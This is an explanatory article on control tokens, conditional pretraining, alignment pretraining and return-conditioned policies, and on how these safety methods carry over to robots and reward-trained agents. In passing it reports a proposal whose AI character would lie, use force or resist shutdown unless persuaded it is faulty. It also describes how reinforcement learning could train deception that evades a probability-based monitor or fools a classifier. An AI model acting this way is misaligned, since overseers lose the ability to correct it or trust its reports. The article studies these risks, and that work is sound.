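# Safety methods built for language models and their limits in agents that are not language models

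## Language models, agents and the systems in between

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and most well-known methods for making AI systems behave were developed around them. Developers put a special symbol, called a control token, before training text to mark what kind of text follows, or they run a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Both methods work on text. Robots, game-playing programs and planning systems produce movements and choices instead, and some learn from a score, without human examples to copy. How well a method made for text works on such a system depends on what the system produces and how it learned its behaviour.

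A family might ask its kitchen robot to clear a table without mentioning that there is a hot kettle on it and a child playing nearby. Most adults would notice both and carry the kettle round the side away from the child, or leave it until last. Robots with roughly this job already exist. *Un robot que pone en orden las habitaciones* (Alvy, 2025) describes one that tidied bedrooms, cleaned a kitchen and cleared a table, controlled by π0.5, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence. In a controlled test, it worked slowly and finished about 90% of its tasks.

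### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that the human writer actually used, and adjusts the network to raise

log p(actual next token | text so far),

the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It repeats this over an enormous body of human writing. To produce a reply, the computer draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

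This procedure does not score whether the text is true or kind. The model reproduces patterns in what people wrote. People have written a great deal about kettles and children, so a chatbot asked about the table will quite likely recommend moving the kettle first. Turning a raw predictor into a chatbot still takes more training, on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that OpenAI needed two years to get from GPT-3, its 2020 model, to ChatGPT.

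### Policies that copy people

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps, where each action changes the situation it faces next. A chatbot's bad sentence stays on the screen as text, whereas a robot that knocks over a kettle has boiling water on the table at its next step, a situation its training may never have covered.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A robot observes the state of its body, its sensor data and its instructions, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. The policy is usually a neural network, and the question is how to train it.

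One answer is to copy people. In imitation learning, humans perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to reproduce what they did. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the objective as maximising the average of

log π(A | O, L, S)

over a set of demonstrations. Here π is the policy, A the sequence of actions that the demonstrator took, O what the robot observed, L the instruction in words and S the earlier context. It is the language model's objective with actions in the place of tokens.

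In 2023 Google researchers took a model that handled images and text and trained it to write robot commands as strings of numbers. They called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model, a name now used for all such policies. In Lee's description, the model receives an image from the robot's camera and a question about what the robot should do, and it returns a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Most of these numbers give the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it should open. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats dozens of times for one task. The movement data came from 13 robots in three test kitchens, where workers carried out more than 130,000 tasks by remote control over 17 months.

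The robot kept some of what the language model had learned. When researchers told it to move a can of cola to Taylor Swift, it pushed the can to a photograph of her, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. So there is some hope that what a language model learns from text about hot kettles also affects how the arm moves. Caution is harder to transfer than a name, because it has to change the arm's movement at each step, and the robot data may contain no examples of it.

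Some vision-language-action models write their movements as tokens. The developers of OpenVLA, an open model that Poria and colleagues discuss, assigned the 256 least-used tokens in a language model's vocabulary to movements. Other models attach a small extra network, called an "action expert", which takes the large model's internal state and produces smooth trajectories directly. Developers like this second design because token-based models manage only about three to five actions a second, which is too slow for much fine control. The action expert's output contains no tokens, so it is further from what text-based methods were built to handle.

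### Learning from reward, and planning

The other way to get a policy is reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts it simply: a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that the person training it sets. The code or model that hands out the reward is the reward function. What the agent learns to maximise is the total over time, called the return:

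G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 when the table is clear and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The short route swings the kettle over the child's head and takes five steps, for a return of about 0.66. The careful route takes eight steps, for a return of about 0.48. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the short route. The reward function has no term for the child, so the danger to her does not lower the return.

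People often confuse the value function with the reward function. The reward function scores what has just happened, while the value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. In chess, the reward arrives only when the game ends, and the value function lets a program rank two positions on move 20. Designers write the reward function and can read it, but the value function is inside a trained network, and its errors can go unnoticed until the agent acts on them.

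Some agents also plan, and they can do so with a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes, especially when the agent acts. The developers of PAN 2, an open-source world model from a university in Abu Dhabi, say that world models predict what happens at the next step, much as language models predict the next word. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 takes a starting scene and a written action and produces a video of the likely result. It becomes part of an agent when a planner uses it to predict the results of many possible actions and chooses among them, but it is not an agent by itself.

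MuZero, which DeepMind built for board games and Atari video games, is the standard example of an agent that is not a language model. It plans without being given the rules of the game. From its own play, it learned a compact internal state, a way to predict how that state changes after any candidate move, and estimates of the reward, the value and the promising moves at each point. Before every move, a tree search explores many imagined continuations and favours those with the highest predicted return. The internal state need not resemble a board or be readable by people. MuZero never saw a human game, so it had no human habits, good or bad.

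### Two questions

These systems differ in whether their behaviour comes from imitating people or from pursuing reward, and in whether they output words or actions.

| System | Where the behaviour comes from | What it puts out | With the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Mostly imitation of human text, adjusted with reward | Words for a person to read | Advice, which a person may ignore |
| Language model using software tools | Imitation, then a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks | Words that a computer carries out | A command sent to a robot or an appliance |
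| Vision-language-action robot | Mostly imitation of human operators | Movements | Movements like those in the demonstrations |
| Game-playing planner such as MuZero | Reward from its own play | Moves in a game | The sequence with the highest predicted return |

Tool-using language models are hard to classify, and they matter most for what follows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, outputs text, but a computer runs some of that text as commands, and a person may see a command only after it has taken effect. Before RT-2, Google had a robot of this mixed kind, in which a model called PaLM-E wrote instructions such as "move the blue block to the left" and a second, smaller model turned them into motion. A text filter can check those instructions, but RT-2 skips them and outputs only numbers for the robot's movements.

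The left-hand side of the grid has blurred as well. Since ChatGPT, developers have trained chatbots partly with reward, using scores from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Since about 2024, the leading developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that must pass its tests. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A 2026 language model that writes code therefore learns partly by imitation and partly from reward, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to a given behaviour. Arguments that reward makes agents more dangerous apply to it at least in part.

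A system can be both a language model and an agent, so it is more useful to ask which of a safety method's assumptions still hold for it than which category it belongs to. A method might assume that the system outputs text, that its training data includes human examples of both good and bad behaviour, or that a person reads the output before anything happens. A kitchen robot may meet none of these assumptions.

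### Who is building agents that are not language models

By late 2026 the most advanced commercial work is on robot policies. Vision-language-action models are the common design, and Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies using them. On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence and a rival, Generalist, each opened a waiting list for outside developers seeking online access to their best models. Google has had a similar list for more than a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

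Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's customers improve a robot by collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One customer runs a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with no operator in the cab. Another had a two-armed robot smoothing parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the service. This is almost entirely imitation learning, so training corrects the failures that someone has seen and then demonstrated how to avoid. A hazard such as a child standing next to a kettle gets into the data only if someone thinks to stage it, or after something has gone wrong.

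The robots are still unreliable in homes. Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids finished 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9% for a version not trained on the company's large dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own results, cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The 56% is more impressive than it looks because Figure counted only whole tasks, but it is still far too low for a robot working in a kitchen. Factories can work around this unreliability in ways that a family cannot. BMW, for example, put up extra safety barriers and partitions when it ran a Figure robot for ten months at its plant in South Carolina.

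David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and pursue reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and Kahn reports that it has since hired several of the people who built AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. Silver objects that language models rely on human knowledge. He wants agents that learn from their own experience and use world models to predict the consequences of their actions, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe the ambition to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything from elementary motor skills upwards, with no pre-training. The record of reinforcement learning so far is in games, where the rules are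 fixed and the score is clear. Outside games, Poria and colleagues find that robots trained this way have done very well on narrow tasks in fixed settings but often struggle elsewhere.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the field, founded a related venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* explains that Oak Lab's agents are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. This complicates safety testing, because a test before release covers only the policy the agent had at that time, and a robot that kept learning in the kitchen would have a different policy months later.

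Some companies are building world models. World Labs released Atlas, a model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, in September 2026, and lists helping robots to plan among the uses of such models. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched after his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. It has gone further towards agents than World Labs. On its website, it proposes models that leave out the unpredictable detail in sensor data, predict the consequences of actions in a simplified internal form, and plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails".

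LeCun presents this as a safety advantage. In a talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. A planner that checks every candidate action against a limit could reject the route over the child's head before the arm moves, and training on text cannot give that assurance. But the check works only if the world model predicts the spill and somebody has specified the limit. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product in three months, so for now the advantage is only in the design.

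## How control tokens steer a language model

A language model trained on web pages learns to write insults, because people on the web write a lot of them. Deleting the offending pages before training would also remove everything else on them, and would leave the model with little basis for recognising insults. Conditional training keeps the bad text and labels it with control tokens, so that the model learns what each label means and its developers can ask for only the good kind. Earlier researchers had used control tokens to set the sentiment or style of a text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used them as a safety method from the start of training.

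### Labelling the training text

The procedure is short.

1. Split every training document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code.
2. Score each segment with a reward function, such as a classifier that estimates how likely the sentence is to be offensive.
3. Put a "good" token in front of the segment if its score meets a threshold, and a "bad" token if it does not.
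4. Train the network on the labelled text in the usual way.
5. To generate, start the text with "good", and from then on set the probability of producing either label to zero.

For a document with segments x¹ to xⁿ and labels c¹ to cⁿ, step 4 maximises

log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole labelled sequence. This is the ordinary language-model objective with some extra tokens in the data. It splits into two terms for each segment:

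log π(cⁱ | everything before) + log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything before).

The right-hand term trains the network to predict what sort of sentence follows each label. The left-hand term trains it to predict, before a sentence begins, whether the sentence will be good or bad. Korbak and colleagues blocked this second prediction during generation, though it has turned out to be an interesting by-product.

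The method was tested on three kinds of bad output. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, scored offensive language, and a sentence counted as good only if its estimated chance of being toxic was below about 0.06%. An automatic detector looked for personal information, such as e-mail addresses and social security numbers. Another program checked whether Python code followed PEP8, the language's style guide. In the last two cases, a single violation made a segment bad.

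Labelling each segment worked much better than labelling whole documents, probably because one nasty sentence in a long, useful discussion gives the network very little information about the rest. The researchers left 1% of segments without a label, which made the model match ordinary text slightly better. For code, they blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" at the start of each new line, and removed those labels afterwards.

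### What the label does to the probabilities

In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result as Bayes' rule applied to text:

π(x | good) = π(x) · P(good | x) / P(good).

Here π(x) is the probability that a model trained without labels would write x, P(good | x) is the probability that the scorer labels x as good, and P(good) is the share of the model's outputs that would get that label. A trained network only approximates this formula, but the formula is a good guide to its behavior.

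Suppose a user has written something rude, and an ordinary model would reply with an insult 20% of the time. The classifier passes 5% of insults and 99% of polite replies. Then

P(good) = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.802,

P(insult | good) = (0.20 × 0.05) / 0.802 ≈ 0.012.

Insults fall from 20% of replies to about 1.2%. The remaining insults are the ones the classifier misses, and they are about a quarter more common than before, because dividing by 0.802 raises the probability of every reply the classifier passes by that much. If the classifier overlooks sarcasm, the model will still be sarcastic under the "good" label.

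The rate of insults also depends on the context. If a user provokes the model so much that an ordinary model would reply with an insult 90% of the time, the same classifier leaves insults at about 31%. The label cuts the odds of an insult by a factor of roughly 20 in both cases, but a determined user can push the odds back up.

Developers could get the same distribution of replies without labels by sampling from an ordinary model and discarding the replies that the classifier rejects. Conditional training uses the classifier in advance to label the training data, so each reply requires only one sample.

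Korbak thinks that staying close to π(x) is a safety feature. People are bad at writing reward functions, and a capable system may maximise one in a way nobody intended. Human text contains a great deal of unstated information about what people want, so a model that stays close to it is more likely to act in ways that people would think of and can follow.

### The 2023 experiment

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens of web text or Python code. The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored their toxicity with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended.

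Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the 13-fold drop measures how well the model learned what Detoxify classifies as toxic. Human readers might find a smaller improvement, particularly if the classifier systematically misses some kinds of toxic text.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering, which drops the worst documents, was the best of the four. It beat conditional training on code style, but on both personal information and code style it reduced general ability the most, as measured by how far a model's output had moved from that of a much larger model. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad sentences, worked well on toxicity and poorly on the other tasks. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning, which give high-scoring sentences more weight, barely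 improved on standard training.

Conditional training reduced ability only slightly, except in writing working programs, where filtering did better. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for standard training.

The researchers also tested whether developers could add the labels later, which would be much cheaper. They took standard models already trained on half or 90% of their data and switched to conditional training for the remainder. The model trained with labels throughout produced about 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when labels covered the second half of the data and 2.3 when they covered only the last tenth. Introducing two new tokens late also made the model noticeably worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens after the switch. It seems easier to teach a model the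 difference between good and bad text from the start of training than to correct it afterwards, at least for models this small.

None of this made the models safe against an adversary. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote prompts meant to provoke each kind of failure, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. But scores rose with every round for all the methods, with no sign of levelling off, roughly as one would expect from the 90% example above.

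Google tried control tokens at a larger scale soon afterwards, in its language model PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues note that it got good results on toxicity with the tokens on only a fraction of the training data.

### Many labels and a warning light

Roger Dearnaley became noticeably more optimistic about AI after reading the paper. He explained why in late 2023 on the forum LessWrong, in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He argued that if two labels can suppress insults, a larger set could suppress many other things. He proposed tags for deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy, for milder traits such as anger, and for context, such as fiction or high stakes.

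The developers would choose which tags to ban for each use. For example, they could ban the tag for angry passages in a customer-service bot but allow it in a novelist's assistant. They could also lower a tag's probability without banning it, so that the model would use it only when the context clearly called for it. They could change these settings mid-reply without retraining the model.

Dearnaley also wanted to use the forecast that the objective already produces. Just before the program sets the probability of the "deceit" tag to zero, it can record that probability. A sudden rise would be a warning that the conversation was pulling the model towards deceit, perhaps because someone was deliberately trying to break its safeguards. This monitor would need no extra model, and in principle it would improve as the language model did, because the same network makes the forecast.

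His best argument is that labelling the training data is much easier than catching a very capable AI in a subtle lie, which may be extremely hard. The classifier only needs to detect lies that people have already told online, and those people were not adapting their lies to beat a classifier. This task does not get harder as the model improves.

Readers raised two good objections. The first was that a model unable to write "bad" text could not explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. Dearnaley replied that the classifier should tag only active deceit, so that a truthful report of someone else's lie would stay untagged. This is reasonable, but it needs a classifier that can distinguish telling a lie from reporting one. The second objection was that anyone who obtains a labelled model's weights can switch on its criminal mode, presumably in a purer form than an unlabelled model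 would supply. Dearnaley accepted this and thought it unwise to publish such a model's weights.

He acknowledges further limits. Somebody has to name each category of bad behaviour in advance, so the method probably fails against a system clever enough to invent new ones. Classifiers are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, so skilled attackers would probably still get through. Labels impose sharp boundaries on things that come in degrees, such as anger. Every change to the categories requires another pretraining run, which is slow and expensive. He expected the approach to work up to roughly human-level AI and did not claim it would work much beyond that.

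### An "AI" mode

In July 2024 Dearnaley proposed a more ambitious version, in which the tags mark who is speaking, in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*. The title refers to Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more data and computation tend to beat elaborate ones.

Developers would generate the entire training set. It would contain human characters, who behave as well or as badly as real people do, and AI characters, who always act for the well-being of humanity as a whole. One pair of tags would enclose everything an AI character said, thought or did, and another pair would enclose the words of any human the AI quoted. Whenever a human character did something selfish or cruel, an AI narrator would comment on it. The model would learn to predict what a desperate man with a knife says to a stranger in a park, and would also learn that the speaker is human.

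At run time, a program would start the text inside the AI's tags, track which tags were open, block any transition the scheme forbids, and stop generation if the model began to leave AI mode. The scheme needs no classifier to label the training data, because whoever generates a passage already knows which character it belongs to.

Dearnaley thinks the worst failure would be a model that drifted into human motives without first closing the AI tag, because the program monitors only the tag. A model might also use bad moral arguments to justify what it was already inclined to do, which he concedes would be hard to test for. The tag governs motives, so the AI character would lie or use force if it judged that this served humanity, and it would accept being shut down only if someone persuaded it that it was faulty. He regards both as acceptable and expects others to disagree.

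He suggests that several copies could check one another. If each stays in character 99% of the time, at least two out of three will do so 99.97% of the time. That figure holds only if the copies fail independently, but copies trained on the same data seem quite likely to fail on the same inputs.

He estimated that a human-level system would need about a quadrillion tokens of such text, which would cost around $40 billion to generate and check at the prices of the time. He guessed that the training run itself would cost about $100 billion.

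### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related method that takes much less work, using a little synthetic text and no tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on the same data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. The documents often describe the AI considering the bad option and explain why it rejected it.

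To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario offers an AI assistant two actions, one misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra documents.

The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the questions, so part of that gain could come from familiarity. But the rate of misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a held-out set of questions with no matching documents, which makes the result considerably more convincing. Still, choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak preferences more than bad ones.

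Removing text about AI from the training data helped less, leaving the rate at 31% on the main questions. Korbak and colleagues found something similar with toxicity. In both experiments, training on examples of the bad behaviour that were marked as bad worked better than training on almost no examples of it.

Developers can set a control token at run time and monitor its probability. The synthetic documents instead change the model's predictions of what an AI assistant will do, and these predictions apply whenever the model takes that role. They add no token that developers could set or monitor, or that users could turn on to get bad behavior.

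The gain survived instruction training and training on preferred answers, which were the same for all the models. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. It scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general benchmarks. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, so developers can try this on a model they already have. This is in slight tension with the finding of Korbak and colleagues that late labels work worse than early ones. However, the two experiments measured different things, and the way a model represents its own role may be easier to change late than its habits of phrasing.

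Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simple. It consists of single questions with two possible answers, and their models were too weak for long tasks or tool use. The extra documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples behaves badly much more widely.

Large developers have adopted the approach anyway. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), the company trains Claude on documents consistent with the constitution it wrote for the model, on good answers to difficult questions, and on a varied set of reinforcement-learning environments. Each lowers the rate of bad behaviour in tests designed to elicit it. The company now thinks the bad behaviour it saw in such tests came mostly from pretraining and that its later training failed to correct it. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, though Anthropic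 is reporting on its own product.

By September 2026 the practice was called alignment midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual recipe. Developers generate varied documents from a short statement of the fact, rule or motive the model should learn, mix them half and half with ordinary pretraining text, and train on the mixture before any instruction training. Labels are also still in use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues whose title claims that conditioning on feedback improves scaling at every stage of training. If that holds up, developers would have both a commercial and a safety reason to label their data.

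### What the method assumes

Conditional training only rescales π(x), the ordinary model's probabilities, so no label can make the model produce behaviour that an ordinary model never would. The method therefore needs a large record of behaviour in the same form as the system's output, with plenty of good examples and enough bad ones to give the bad label a meaning. The web provides this for text. Synthetic documents can fill gaps, but they are also text, and the form of the examples may matter more than one would hope. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that Claude behaved better in tests when its training examples included descriptions of software tools, even if the examples never used them. A kitchen robot would need a similar record of movements, with many recorded examples of good and bad ways to carry a kettle past a child. Korbak's argument that human text keeps a model's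 behaviour understandable also depends on having such a record. MuZero learned from its own play, so it had no human record to stay close to.

The method also assumes that a short segment carries enough information to label it. This is nearly true for insults, but whether a line of code breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it. Deceit is much harder to label, because the same sentence is a lie or an honest mistake depending on what the speaker believed. Half a second of a robot's arm swinging to the left might be safe or might be the start of a movement that scalds a child, depending on where the child is and what the arm does next. People also disagree about labels. In two well-known studies that Korbak cites, pairs of annotators agreed on which of two answers was better only 68% and 72% of the time.

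Finally, the predictor must have no stake in the label. Dearnaley writes, "The LLM isn't agentic: it isn't fighting you or interested in deceiving you". In conditional training, the labels describe text that people wrote, and nothing the network does can change them. Training only pushes it to predict them accurately, which is why the "deceit" probability could serve as a warning.

Reinforcement learning changes that pressure. Suppose developers start every attempt at a task with "good" and reward whatever succeeds. If a deceptive attempt succeeds, training strengthens deception under the "good" label, and the label gradually comes to mean "whatever gets the reward". If the developers also penalise the model whenever the warning light comes on, training favours deception that does not set it off. Dearnaley warned about part of this danger, telling developers to be careful about using the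 classifier's output as a reward because the model could learn to fool the classifier.

It is unclear how serious this is for current models, which get a great deal of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried finetuning with reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were not competitive. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning that rewards checkable success on tasks. Dearnaley welcomed Anthropic's results in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026), but one commenter objected that Anthropic had not shown that the good behaviour survives reinforcement learning towards other goals, and did not expect it to.

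## Control tokens in systems that act

A robot's logs contain good and bad runs, much as the web contains polite and rude sentences. Developers can label the runs, train a policy on all of them and then set the label to "good" when the robot acts. Reinforcement-learning researchers have done roughly this since 2019. The method works less reliably for actions than for text, because the label on a run usually depends on events in the robot's environment as well as on its actions.

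### Conditioning on a score

Most of this research is on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. The best-known system is the decision transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses a transformer, the type of network inside language models, to predict actions.

1. Record many runs, noting at each step what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received.
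2. For each step, add up the rewards from there to the end of the run.
3. Train the network to predict each action from the history so far and that total.
4. In use, supply a target total, and subtract each reward from it as the agent goes along.

Step 3 maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s, g),

where a is the action, s is the history and g is the total, which takes the place of the control token. Policies of this kind are called return-conditioned. *RvS* (2021), whose title is short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", also covers policies conditioned on a goal, such as the kettle standing at the far end of the table.

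Suppose the kitchen robot loses one point for every step until the table is clear. The short route over the child's head scores −5, and the careful route scores −8. A policy with a target of −5 takes the short route. With a target of −8, it takes the careful route, but only because that route happens to take eight steps.

With unlimited data, the trained policy is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

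as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show. Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took action a in that situation, and P(g | s, a) is how often a run that included the action ended with the total g. This is the formula for conditional training on text, with a score in the place of "good". It has the same limit too, since no target can call up an action that nobody recorded.

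### Near-certain worlds and well-covered outcomes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for these policies. The world has to be nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same situation almost always has the same result, and the recorded runs have to include the outcome that the developer wants. Say that the world departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, and that at least a share α of the runs reach the target from any starting situation. The policy then falls short of its target, on average, by at most

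ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where H is the number of steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

If ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall on a task of 10 steps is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. For a task of 100 steps, the formula gives a maximum shortfall of 120 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second completes 100 steps in two seconds. The formula gives the worst case, and many policies will do better, but the researchers built small examples in which the shortfall is about that large.

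In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero and the guarantee is perfect, given unlimited data. With limited data, rare outcomes are still a problem because the method learns from whole runs, and runs that go well from start to finish can be extremely rare. In one of the paper's deterministic examples, the policy needs roughly 10^(H/2) recorded runs to learn the better first move in a task of H steps, which is ten billion runs for a task of 20 steps.

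Methods that learn a value function can learn from single steps, so they can combine the good beginning of one run with the good end of another, which return-conditioned policies cannot do in general. For example, if one operator carried the kettle safely and then dropped the plates, and another spilled the kettle and then stacked the plates perfectly, the data would contain a good example of each task but no run that was good throughout.

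One test of this used a simulated point that moved around a plane. The recorded runs were random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. In one version, a "ring of fire" around the goal penalised every moment spent inside it. Any walk that reached the goal had probably lost more in the ring than it gained, so runs with a positive score were very rare, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive score. They did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal. On standard benchmarks, value-based methods did better on most of the datasets, but return-conditioned policies did better on one that had only 25 human demonstrations of decent quality.

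The ring of fire looks quite like a safety problem because the developer wants an outcome that is rare in the data, and the usual way of reaching the goal involves harm.

### The luck problem

Suppose half of the kitchen robot's recorded runs are careful and never hurt anyone. The other half are reckless, and 10% of those scald the child. The developers label a run "safe" if nothing went wrong, train on all the runs, and then set the label to "safe" when they operate the robot.

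Of all the runs, 50% are careful, 45% are reckless and lucky, and 5% are reckless and end in a scald. The "safe" label covers the first two groups, so

P(reckless | safe) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47.4%.

The policy is reckless 47.4% of the time and scalds the child in 4.74% of runs. Without any label, it would have scalded the child in 5% of runs, so the control token removed about a twentieth of the harm.

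In the previous section's example of a rude user, the "good" label cut the odds of an insult by a factor of about 20. Here it multiplies the odds of recklessness by 0.9, the chance that a reckless run ends without an accident. The label gets weaker as accidents get rarer, which is bad for safety because the worst accidents tend to be rare. If reckless runs caused a scald one time in a thousand, 49.97% of the policy's behaviour would still be reckless with the label.

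More data of the same kind does not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. The developers could repeat the procedure by collecting and labelling new runs from the latest policy. Each round would multiply the odds of an accident by another 0.9, so they would need 21 rounds to bring the accident rate below 1%, and every round would include real accidents.

Labelling by expected harm solves the problem. If someone knows that the reckless way of carrying the kettle causes a scald 10% of the time, they can label every reckless run "unsafe", including the 90% that cause no scald. The "safe" label then covers only careful runs, and the trained policy is never reckless.

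*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a gambling game. The player can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The recorded player chose at random among the three options. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, a third came from that gamble and two thirds from the certain reward, so a policy with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, whereas always taking the certain reward would average 1.

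They also proved that a policy conditioned on a label can consistently reach the outcome the label names if and only if the label carries no information about chance events in the environment. "Nobody got hurt" fails this test because it gives information about which way the child moved. "The kettle stayed a metre from the child" passes if the robot alone controls that distance, but probably fails if the child can run towards the kettle.

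### Why text mostly escapes

A toxicity classifier scores a sentence from its words alone, so chance can't make the same sentence toxic on one occasion and harmless on another. The classifier in the earlier example passed 5% of insults, but it would pass the same ones every time, and a better classifier would catch them. By contrast, when a reckless run ends well by luck, its label is correct because nothing went wrong, so a more accurate check of the outcome would give the same label.

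Text loses this protection when developers label it by its effects. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice that the user ignores, and a label based only on the user's health a week later would mark the advice as good. Paster and colleagues include conversation among the real tasks that involve chance. Similarly, a language model that uses software tools and deletes files without checking will sometimes delete only junk, and a label for "task finished, nothing broken" would mark this behaviour as good. The difference between labelling what the system did and labelling what happened afterwards therefore matters for some language models as well as for robots.

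### Labels with the luck taken out

Paster and colleagues proposed a fix called ESPER. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and a second network predicts what the environment will do next. Training pushes the first network to form groups that reveal what the agent tends to do but do not improve the second network's predictions. Runs that differ only in luck should then end up in the same group. ESPER labels every run with its group's average return and trains a return-conditioned policy on those labels.

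They compared it with the decision transformer and conservative Q-learning, which learns deliberately cautious estimates of how good each action is. The best possible average score on each task was 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

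The Connect Four opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, and one player in the data always dropped its pieces there. That player's wins presumably came from the opponent's lapses, so copying it was a poor strategy when the opponent defended the column. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to the full five million frames did not improve the ordinary return-conditioned policy.

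These are small games, and ESPER depends on a decent model of how the environment behaves. According to the paper, the method may fail where such a model is hard to learn. A kitchen with a child in it is quite likely to be such an environment. Training can also be sensitive to settings, and different groupings of the same data can give different results.

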